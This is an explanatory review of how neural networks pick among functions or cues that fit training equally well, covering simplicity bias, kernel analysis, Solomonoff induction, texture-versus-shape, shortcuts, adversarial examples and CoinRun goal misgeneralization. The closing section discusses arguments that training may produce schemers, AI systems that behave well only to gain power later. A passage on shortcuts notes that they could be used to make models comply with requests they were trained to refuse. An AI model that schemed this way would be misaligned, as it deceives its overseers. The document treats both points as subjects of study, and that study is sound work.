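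They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up very often, whereas a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies covered as many orders of magnitude as the sample could show. The r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(89r), so the most common one had a probability of about 1%. Extending the formula to all possible functions gives a range of 39 orders of magnitude, though no sample could check that. Drawing the parameters from other distributions hardly changed how probability fell with rank.

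To find out whether the common functions were simple, they needed a measure of complexity. The ideal one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the function's list of outputs, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which cuts the list into "words" and starts a new word when it meets a stretch of digits it hasn't seen before. A repetitive list has few words and an irregular one has many. The complexity is

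K(f) = log₂(128) · (words reading forwards + words reading backwards) / 2

so each word adds 7 bits. (The two constant functions get a complexity of 7.) Every function with a high probability had a low K. The pattern also held when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, or by how often the output changes when an input does.

### Why a common function has to be simple

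The measurements fit an upper limit that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a wide range of systems:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here a and b depend on the network but not on the function. With a = 1, every 10 extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about 1,000.

The limit holds because a probable function has a short description. Suppose a short program can specify the network and how its parameters are drawn. Given enough time, that program could compute P(f) for every function and assign shorter codewords to more probable functions. An efficient code of this kind uses about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f. The program and the codeword together fully describe f, so K(f) cannot be much more than log₂(1/P(f)) plus the length of the program. Solving for P(f) gives the limit with a = 1, but a has to be fitted when K is only an estimate.

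This argument shows that a complex function cannot be common, but not that every simple function is common or even that the network is biased. A network that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions the same tiny probability would also satisfy the limit. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, and their evidence for the bias comes from the sampling. They also used an approximation to estimate the probability of each way a four-layer convolutional network could label 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Labellings that put fewer photographs close to a decision boundary were far more probable.

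The small network also generalized better when the function it had to learn was simpler. On completely random functions it did no better than guessing, as the No Free Lunch theorem requires.

### Weakening the bias

A correlation like this leaves room for some other property of the network to be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, therefore changed the strength of the bias and watched what happened to generalization. They used ten-layer networks on the same seven-input problem, with tanh units, whose response is an S-shaped curve. When the random weights of such a network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the functions become more irregular. Raising the standard deviation of the weights, σ, from 1 to 8 weakened the preference for simple functions. (In ReLU networks the same change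 does almost nothing.)

They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 did much worse than those with σ = 1, and on very complex targets both did badly. With σ = 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target, while with σ = 8 training usually found functions more complex than the target.

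What makes this surprising is that the σ = 8 networks still had an enormous bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that their simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That isn't enough, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2ᴷ. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability of complexity K is proportional to

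2ᴷ · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

With α = 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. This is close to the measured result for σ = 1. With α = 0.8, a random network is about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 50. So even if the bias weakens only fairly slightly, the learner produces mostly complex functions.

In this small system, most of the difference in results between the two values of σ came from the prior. Larger starting weights also change how gradient descent behaves, as Peleg and Hein found in their comparison with random search, but Mingard and colleagues could predict the outcome without using gradient descent. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs has a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of getting m random examples right, which is about 0.1% for an error of 10% and 64 examples. Mingard and colleagues averaged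 this chance over the five most accurate functions of each complexity, then multiplied it by the prior probability of that complexity. The result closely matched the complexities of trained networks for both values of σ.

The evidence for bigger networks is more indirect. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights were again associated with more complex random functions and worse test results, but these systems were too large to make the same prediction. Mingard and colleagues also expect the optimizer to add useful biases, and think these account for much of the progress in large models such as GPT-4.

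### Slow and fast patterns

Sampling random networks leaves out the path that training takes. Another theory follows gradient descent step by step and finds a bias towards functions that vary slowly. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. In a very wide network each parameter moves so little during training that the output is nearly a linear function of the changes:

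f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting point and g(x) lists how much the output at x would change with each parameter. Let rᵢ be the error on example i, meaning the prediction minus the desired output, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the parameters by

−η · [r₁g(x₁) + … + rₘg(xₘ)]

and therefore changes the output at xᵢ by

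−η · [Kᵢ₁r₁ + … + Kᵢₘrₘ], where Kᵢⱼ = g(xᵢ) · g(xⱼ)

The table of numbers K is the kernel. Its entry Kᵢⱼ gives the effect on the output at xᵢ of correcting an error at xⱼ. The list of errors r thus becomes r − ηKr. If v is an eigenvector of K, a pattern for which Kv = λv, each step multiplies the part of the error along v by 1 − ηλ. After t steps the remaining fraction is

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ exp(−ηλt)

For example, two similar inputs might have K₁₁ = K₂₂ = 1 and K₁₂ = 0.9. The desired outputs are 3 and 1, and the network starts by predicting 0 for both. The errors are therefore −3 and −1. They can be split into a shared part, −2 on both inputs, and a difference part, −1 on the first input and +1 on the second. The shared pattern (1, 1) has λ = 1.9, and the difference pattern (1, −1) has λ = 0.1.

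With η = 0.01, 200 steps leave about 2% of the shared error, exp(−3.8), but about 82% of the error in the difference, exp(−0.2). The predictions are then about 2.1 and 1.8, so the network has learned the average of the two outputs but very little of the difference between them. The predictions come close to 3 and 1 only after 3,800 steps, when the error in the difference has also fallen to 2%.

The same thing happens with many inputs. Neighbouring inputs usually have similar gradients, so corrections to a slowly varying pattern reinforce each other, while corrections to a rapidly oscillating one mostly cancel. For two-layer ReLU networks with inputs on a circle, Basri and colleagues showed in 2019 that λ falls roughly as 1/k² for a wave with k cycles, so a wave with ten cycles takes about 100 times as many steps to learn as a wave with one. That year, Rahaman and colleagues trained ordinary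 deep networks on sums of sine waves and found that they learned the low frequencies first.

So far this concerns only the order of learning, and a network trained for long enough will fit both patterns at the training points. The bias on new inputs arises as it did in the example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5, where gradient descent ended at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. If the outputs must change by c₁ along one eigenvector of unit length, c₂ along the next and so on, the squared length of the smallest parameter change that does this is

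c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + …

The penalty for a change of 1 is 1/1.9, or about 0.5, along the shared pattern and 10 along the difference pattern. Training therefore ends at a function that passes through all the training points with as little rapid variation as possible.

Mingard and colleagues point out that such calculations show how a kernel's large eigenvalues must align with a target for the network to generalize, but not why they align with so many real problems. The linear approximation also rules out any change in the network's internal features. Ordinary networks do develop new features, and in Kumar and colleagues' grokking experiment, the network generalized only after it had done so.

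### Sensitivity to single inputs

For functions of zeros and ones, the closest thing to frequency is sensitivity. The sensitivity at a given combination of inputs is the number of inputs that would change the output if flipped alone. The function's average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all combinations.

| Function of seven inputs | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first input | 1 |
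| Majority (1 if at least four inputs are 1) | 2.2 |
| A typical random function | 3.5 |
| Parity (1 if an odd number of inputs are 1) | 7 |

Parity shows why the definition of simplicity matters. A very short program can compute it, yet it has the highest possible sensitivity, twice that of a typical random function. Parity would therefore be easy for a learner that favoured short programs but hard for one that favoured low sensitivity.

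Transformers behave like the second kind of learner. In 2022 Bhattamishra and colleagues compared them with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. With random parameters, transformers were more biased towards low-sensitivity functions than LSTMs were. During training, both learned low-sensitivity functions first, but the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. When the target depended on only a few of the inputs, transformers generalized almost perfectly even if some training labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted.

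In 2024, Hahn and Rofin offered an explanation for a bias against parity that does not depend on program length. They proved that a transformer whose output is sensitive to many parts of a long input must lie at an isolated point in parameter space, where small changes to the parameters destroy the function. Neither training nor a random draw of parameters is likely to land near such a point.

### Tasks that need complex functions

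A bias towards simple functions is useful only if the target is simple. Designers can change this bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Damien Teney and colleagues used an algorithm to design the activation function, a curve made of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trains a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop then adjusts the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round of training uses new starting weights so that the curve doesn't suit only one network. They measured a trained network's complexity by moving in a straight line from one training example to another and adding up the rises and falls in the output.

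For classifying small images, learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a function very like GeLU, a smoothed version already in wide use. The result changed when the networks did the same task as regression, which for handwritten digits means outputting the number 7 for a picture of a 7. ReLU networks did clearly worse at this, learned activation functions helped, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. The pictures and the right answers were the same in both cases, so whether a preference for simplicity suits a problem depends partly on how the designers pose it.

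Tables of data are another case. A shop's sales may jump from Saturday to Sunday, a change of only one day, whereas two nearly identical photographs seldom need different labels. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some ReLU was already close to it.

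A network's bias also involves more than complexity. On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. These experiments used small networks, but they show that the preference for simple functions depends on design choices. Even a strong preference that suits most of a dataset can lead to errors when a simple cue is the wrong one.

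### Solomonoff induction

Every measure so far depends on some choice, such as the order of the 128 inputs or the idea that nearby numbers should have similar outputs. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a more general bias, towards anything that a short program can produce. If a universal computer, which can run any program, is given random bits as its program, M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x. The random bits match a particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so strings with short programs get most of the probability. Comparing M(x0) with M(x1) gives a prediction for the next bit after x.

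M is equivalent to a weighted average of all the predictors that programs can define. If predictor ν has weight w, then M(x) is at least w · ν(x), and taking logarithms gives

loss of M − loss of ν ≤ log₂(1/w)

where the loss is log₂(1/probability) added up over the whole sequence. A predictor with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can therefore beat M by at most 1,000 bits in total. Over a million predictions that comes to 0.001 bits each.

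But the length of a program depends on the programming language. The shortest programs for the same task in two universal languages differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter that translates one language into the other, but with limited data that interpreter can be longer than everything else. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can design a code that gives the shortest codewords to whatever the prior favours. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Leike and Hutter that any way of acting in any environment can be optimal under some choice of universal computer.

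Long-run success does not require a preference for short programs either. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) defines a universally reliable predictor as one whose predictions converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1, for every source that a computer could simulate. Any weighted average that gives each of those sources some weight meets this definition, however the weight is divided among them.

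Ebtekar and colleagues measure simplicity relative to what the learner already knows, not in an absolute sense. They give the universal computer a library q containing all of that information, and count only what a program must add to it. A bare computer needs a long program to print *Hamlet*, but a computer with Internet access can fetch it with a one-line command. If the learner has a better programming language, the library includes that too. On this account, f₁(x) = x was a better guess than the cubic f₂ because a short program can choose it after seeing one example. A program that chose f₂ before seeing all three examples would have to contain information equivalent to those examples.

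Their main theorem concerns a rival predictor with code p. Write M_q for Solomonoff's predictor with the library q, and M_{p,q} for the same predictor with p added to the library. The information that p contains about the data x, beyond what is in q, is

I(p : x) = log₂(1/M_q(x)) − log₂(1/M_{p,q}(x))

or the number of bits that having p saves in describing x. The theorem is that

loss of M_q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant

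where the constant depends only on the universal computer. The proof is short. A computer with p in its library needs only a short, fixed program to run p, and random bits spell out that program with some fixed probability. So M_{p,q}(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives to x. The rival's lead over M_q is therefore at most log₂(M_{p,q}(x)/M_q(x)) plus a constant, and that logarithm is I(p : x).

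Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips and the rival p stores them in its code. The rival predicts perfectly, M_q has a loss of about 1,000 bits, and p contains 1,000 bits of information about the data. Now suppose the rival stores a billion coin flips unrelated to the data. The older bound would allow it a lead of a billion bits, because its code is that long, but the new bound allows almost no lead. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data that wasn't in the library, so clever design alone can't produce a winning rival.

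The theorem needs no assumptions about the data because it guarantees only that M_q will do nearly as well as the methods it is compared with. If no available method can predict the data, M_q can't either. Learners with different libraries may also make different predictions. The theorem seems a fair answer to the complaint that the choice of language is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that short programs will continue to predict the world well.

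### Do real networks resemble the ideal?

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, since that would require knowing which programs eventually produce output. Ebtekar and colleagues note that for every predictor a computer can run, another runs about as fast and, on some sequence, outperforms it by a margin that grows without limit, by confidently predicting the opposite of what the first one predicts. Their theorem is about Solomonoff's ideal predictor, and whether neural networks come close to it is an empirical question. They call their own evidence preliminary.

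Some of the evidence comes from the experiments on seven-input functions. More comes from Grau-Moya and colleagues, who in 2024 trained networks on the outputs of randomly generated programs and got them to approximate Solomonoff's predictions for new sequences. This shows that networks can learn to make such predictions when their training data come from random programs, but not that ordinary training leads them to do so.

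Being close to the ideal on average may also be less useful than it sounds. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be close to Solomonoff's and still make errors on a particular source that grow almost exponentially with the source's complexity. This is probably because a source with complexity K has a weight of only about 2⁻ᴷ in the average. An average discrepancy of 0.001 bits could hide a discrepancy of about 1,000 bits on a source of complexity 20, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

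Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, compares networks with a more modest ideal, the smallest circuit that fits the data. A circuit here is a set of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops, so its size reflects the amount of computation as well as the length of the description. He studies residual networks, in which each layer adds something to a running list of numbers, and measures their parameters with a weighted sum. In its simplest form the sum is

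R = |θ₁| · s₁ + |θ₂| · s₂ + …

where sᵢ is how strongly the output responds to parameter θᵢ. If R is small, one can delete most of the connections at random, rescale the rest, and change the output by no more than ε while keeping about R²/ε² of them. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1 that leaves about 10,000 connections, however large the original network was. The calculation is approximate, and Jacot's proof uses a more complicated version of R.

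A network with a small R can therefore be turned into a small circuit. Jacot also proves the converse for functions that are continuous enough, which is that a function with small circuits has a residual network with a small R. But going from a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates, so if the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing R only guarantees one with up to about a million, ignoring constants. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs very few gates but fails the continuity condition, so R measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness.

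Searching directly for the smallest circuit is extremely slow, because no known method is much better than trying them all. Jacot proves that when functions are hard enough to approximate that halving the error takes more than four times as many gates, a mixture of several functions with small circuits also has a fairly small circuit. This property, called convexity, usually allows gradient descent to find the best solution without getting stuck. He has not proved that gradient descent makes R small in these networks, and lists such a proof as a goal for future work.

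## What does a network learn when several cues or goals fit its training equally well?

Training data often contain several cues that lead to the same answers. This causes underspecification, in which many different models do equally well on the training data and on ordinary test data but behave differently on other inputs. The stars and moons were a small example, since shape and location both gave the right label. To find out which cue a network has learned, researchers set up a cue conflict. They train the network on examples in which the cues agree, test it on examples in which each cue points to a different answer, and count how often the network gives the answer that each cue points to.

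### Two cues that always agree

Logistic regression, about the simplest classifier there is, shows how one cue can win although the loss treats both alike. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two cues, a and b, which both equal y throughout training. The only difference is that the first cue reaches the model multiplied by 3. The model computes

score = w₁ · 3a + w₂ · b

and predicts the sign of the score. The loss on an example is ln(1 + exp(−y · score)). In training, y · score always equals 3w₁ + w₂, so the loss depends only on that sum. The weights (5/3, 0) and (0, 5) both give a sum of 5 and a loss of about 0.007. When the cues conflict, a model with the first pair of weights always follows a, and a model with the second pair always follows b.

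Gradient descent from zero finds neither of these. Every step adds a multiple of (3, 1) to the weights, so they always have the form (3c, c), and

score = 3c · 3a + c · b = 9c · a + c · b

Because w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂ and each unit of w₁ has three times the effect, a has nine times as much effect on the score as b. When the cues conflict, with a = +1 and b = −1, the score is 8c, so the model always follows a. Adam would make the two weights equal, which would lower the ratio from 9 to 3, but the model would still follow a in every conflict.

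The example depends on the cues never disagreeing in training. If both cues are sometimes wrong, the loss normally has a single lowest point, and a model that trains for long enough reaches it whatever the scale of the cues, since a smaller weight makes up for a larger input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) did find that linear models trained on noisy cues had little bias towards the amplified one, but networks with a hidden layer had a clear bias towards it.

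### Texture and shape

In photographs, too, shape and texture can fit the training labels equally well. A cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, and a classifier could learn either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. They made 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and showed them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the share of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture.

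| | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 81% |

The last row comes from a test of why the networks followed texture. Perhaps ImageNet simply doesn't require shape. A network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an outline, still has the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. So Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which broke the link between texture and label. On the repainted set the patch network managed only 10%, and a new ResNet-50 learned to follow shape. The architecture and the task were the same as before, so the difference lay in the data. (The training objective can shift the preference too.)

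This became one of the best-known findings about image networks, but later work has challenged it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave networks far more texture to use. The people in the original study answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have pushed them towards shape. A more basic problem is that a network can follow one cue over another because it is prominent in the test picture, even if the network hardly needs that cue for ordinary photographs.

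Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The comparison between cues is not quite fair, though, because by their own measures this kind of filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The comparison between people and networks is safer because both saw the same pictures. Under the 6 × 6 shuffle, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%.

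Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticize how the cue-conflict test is scored. A network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks were allowed to answer with any of their labels, they named the shape in the original conflict pictures only 4% of the time and the texture 21%, so the score is based on a minority of their answers. Kim and colleagues instead test networks on clean shapes and clean textures separately, and record how high the correct label ranks. On this test, a ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older test. But because the new test never puts the cues in conflict, it measures only how well a network can use each one alone. A network could use both equally well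 and still follow texture whenever they disagree.

Two families of large vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, rely more on shape than on texture on the same test. A bias towards texture is therefore at most a property of certain networks trained on ImageNet in a certain way.

Researchers now test cue conflicts in models that take in both pictures and text. In one test in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the colour in a picture conflicted with the colour that language would lead a model to expect. With clear pictures, the models reported the colour in the picture 64 to 79% of the time. In another test, a picture and a sentence gave slightly different values for the same quantity. All six models gave the picture more weight when it was the more reliable of the two, so a model need not rely on only one of two conflicting cues.

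### Simple cues against reliable ones

Texture and shape differ in too many ways to show why networks rely on one more than the other, and artificial data allow cleaner tests. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made pictures of two classes, one with a handwritten 0 above a small photograph of a car and the other with a 1 above a truck. A network trained only on the photographs got 95.4% right, and networks of four different architectures trained on the joined pictures all reached 100%. When Shah and colleagues swapped the photographs at random between test pictures, the outputs of the networks trained on joined pictures hardly changed. When they swapped the digits instead, those networks did no better than chance, which showed that they had learned nothing usable from the photographs.

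A network can learn a simple cue even when a more reliable one is available. In another dataset, one coordinate separated the classes with a single cut but gave the right label at most 95% of the time. Each of the other coordinates was perfectly reliable, but the two classes lay along it in seven alternating bands, so using it took six cuts. Networks trained without the simple coordinate learned the bands and got everything right. When it was included, they did not use the bands and got about 95% on test data, even after Shah and colleagues searched over the training settings. These networks fit 98% or more of their training examples, so they must have memorized many of the examples whose labels the simple coordinate did not determine.

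The result also limits what one can conclude from the largest-margin theorem for linear classifiers. In Shah and colleagues' data, a boundary that used every coordinate would have had a much larger margin than the one the networks found. It is less certain how far this extends to ordinary data, and Teney and colleagues found with their collages that the activation function matters too.

The claim that networks learn the simple cue is of little use unless we can tell in advance which cue is simple. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured this before training. They fitted a linear classifier to the internal values of an untrained network and checked how well it could read off the colour, shape and texture of objects in artificial pictures. Colour was easiest, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these cues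 predicted the label perfectly, and afterwards the order was the same. One of these networks was a ResNet-50, an architecture that had followed texture after training on ImageNet, so which cue is easier evidently depends on the pictures as well as the network.

Hermann and Lampinen also measured how a cue's ease and reliability affect whether a network uses it. Their inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string contained an easy cue, which a single layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which requires combining several digits. The hard cue was right 90% of the time. A five-layer network relied on the hard cue when the easy one was unreliable, but when the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network relied on that instead.

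Hermann and colleagues later used "predictivity" for how often a cue gives the right label and "availability" for how easily a network can extract it. Amplifying a cue, as with the factor of 3 in the logistic example, makes it more available. They compared networks with the statistically best classifier for the same data, which depends only on predictivity. When one cue was right 90% of the time and another was right 85% of the time but amplified 64 times as much, networks relied on the second more than the best classifier would, and the difference was greater for deeper networks. Making an object larger in a picture had a similar effect.

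They also derived a condition for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, using the neural tangent kernel and some approximations. Such a network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

a₁ · μ₁ > a₂ · μ₂

where a is a cue's amplification and μ is the distance between a class's average and the boundary, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. The less reliable cue therefore needs only about 1.24 times the amplification to come out ahead. The condition gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which may be tiny at that point. For linear networks the difference in sensitivity is always zero.

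Availability also depends on what a network has already learned. *Representation biases* (2025) found that training a network on the harder cue first narrowed the gap between the two cues in the network's internal values, though learning order did not account for the whole gap.

### Shortcuts in language models

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in training but isn't the one the designers meant the model to use. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and any definition has to compare at least two cues.

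Text often contains several cues that a network could learn to use. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The task should be impossible without the premise. Yet in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small language model trained on the hypotheses alone got 61.6% right, where guessing would give 33.3%. The same architecture trained on both sentences got 89.4%. Many of the answers in this dataset can therefore be predicted from the wording of the hypotheses, but these scores don't establish how much the model trained on both sentences relies on that wording. Testing that would require examples in which the wording of the hypothesis suggests one answer and the premise makes another correct.

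*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate certain sentence structures with particular topics and lose accuracy when a familiar structure appears with a different topic. This weakness could also be used to make models comply with harmful requests they were trained to refuse. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative because their training data are secret and may not contain the pattern. The experiments also left out models that reason step by step before answering. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), accidental associations in training text led models to make false statements confidently and consistently. Larger models made them too, and standard detection methods missed them.

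Having a model write out its reasoning doesn't remove shortcuts either. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems such as (a − b) × c, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 38. The models had to write out the value of a − b before the answer. But if c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a − b is, and if c is 19, the answer is 0 half the time. On problems with such values of c, the models' answers depended less on the value they had written for a − b. When c is 0, a model that skips this step still gets the right answer, so this kind of shortcut is hard to notice from the answers alone.

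### Adversarial examples

Networks can also learn cues that people can't see, unlike texture or a telltale phrase. An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for people to notice that makes a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these errors come from cues that do predict the label. Researchers had mostly treated the errors as a malfunction.

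A cue can be reliable even if it is invisible. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is brighter by 0.01 on average in one class and darker by 0.01 in the other, with random variation 20 times as large. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But summed over all the pixels, the shifts come to 100 in one class and −100 in the other, while the random variation, if it is independent from pixel to pixel, comes to only about 20. The total therefore nearly always identifies the class. It is also easy to reverse, because changing every pixel by 0.02 turns 100 into −100.

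Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds after the worst small change δ to each input:

average of [smallest value of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

The sum over pixels is useful but not robust. The usual training loss is computed only on unaltered inputs, so it does not distinguish useful features that are robust from those that are not.

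To test whether real networks use features of this kind, they slightly altered ordinary photographs so that a standard classifier assigned each one to a different class, and they labelled each photograph with that class. In one version the new labels followed a fixed rule, so every dog was labelled "cat", every cat "bird" and so on. To a person, every label in this training set is wrong. They trained a new network on the set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

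The fixed rule creates a cue conflict. In training, the visible dog and the faint cat pattern both match the label "cat". In a normal photograph of a dog, the visible dog still points to "cat", but the faint pattern points to "dog". A network that had learned only the visible cues would get every test photograph wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the network got 44% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right, where guessing would give 10%.

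The first classifier must have been sensitive to the faint patterns, because they changed its output. The second network's score shows that these patterns also predict the true classes of normal photographs. The accuracy objective therefore rewards a classifier for using them, and it doesn't favour cues that people can see. But it doesn't require the faint patterns either. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist small changes. A network trained on that set with the ordinary loss also resisted such changes fairly well.

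Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied by constructing adversarial examples that fool a classifier, but from which a new network learns nothing that works on normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that predictive features are one source of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this distinction and treats examples like Nakkiran's as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Showing that a network uses a real pattern in the data therefore takes a further test besides fooling it, such as training a second network on the adversarial examples.

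Another objection, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, is that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even without the small changes. On this view, the second network may be copying the first, whose outputs supplied the labels. Ilyas and colleagues answer that the experiment works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying weights, and that if it copies useful features, that is what they had proposed. Their reply seems right, but the 44% still doesn't measure how much an ordinary classifier depends on faint patterns when visible cues agree with them.

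### Coins and the end of the level

The same ambiguity arises for programs that act. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that ran to the right and an agent that looked for the coin would have earned the same reward.

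Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains competent in the new situation but acts as though it had a different goal. Unlike in reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want, the agent here earns a low reward. The coin did have some effect, since agents picked it up more often than they would have by accident if it had been invisible.

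Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go to it far more reliably. This may be because running to the end no longer earned the reward in those levels, so training rewarded the two goals differently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agents then found it wherever it was in a level.

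A few exceptions are not always enough to make a network learn the intended cue. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues' networks likewise relied on the simple coordinate even though it could not classify every example correctly. The number of exceptions needed probably depends on how much harder the intended cue is to learn.

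The CoinRun agents' behaviour fits both "run to the right" and "go to the wall". To separate these, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agents ran straight through it all 114 times they reached it. The training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The part that chose the moves and the critic had thus learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels.

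Other agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In another game, agents earned rewards by using keys to open chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

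Calling any of this a "goal" needs some justification, because a program that repeats memorized moves doesn't have one in any useful sense. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable an agent's path is if it is heading for some goal, averaged over possible goals, with how probable it is if the agent follows some fixed mechanical rule, averaged over possible rules. If the first probability is larger, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while the path of a program that got stuck after its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is impractical for anything much larger than this grid world.

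### Can counting goals predict which one wins?

When many goals fit a network's training equally well, one might try to predict which kind it will learn by counting them. In a 2023 report, the researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed an argument of this kind about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training only because doing so helps them gain power later. According to the argument, almost any ambitious long-term goal could give a system that reason to behave well, while a system that isn't a schemer must have a much narrower kind of goal. Most of the goals that fit the training therefore belong to schemers, so training will probably produce one. The strict version of the argument depends on the possible goals being about equally likely. In a "hazy" version, the conclusion is only that, with so many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves real weight unless there is some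 reason to think that training avoids it.

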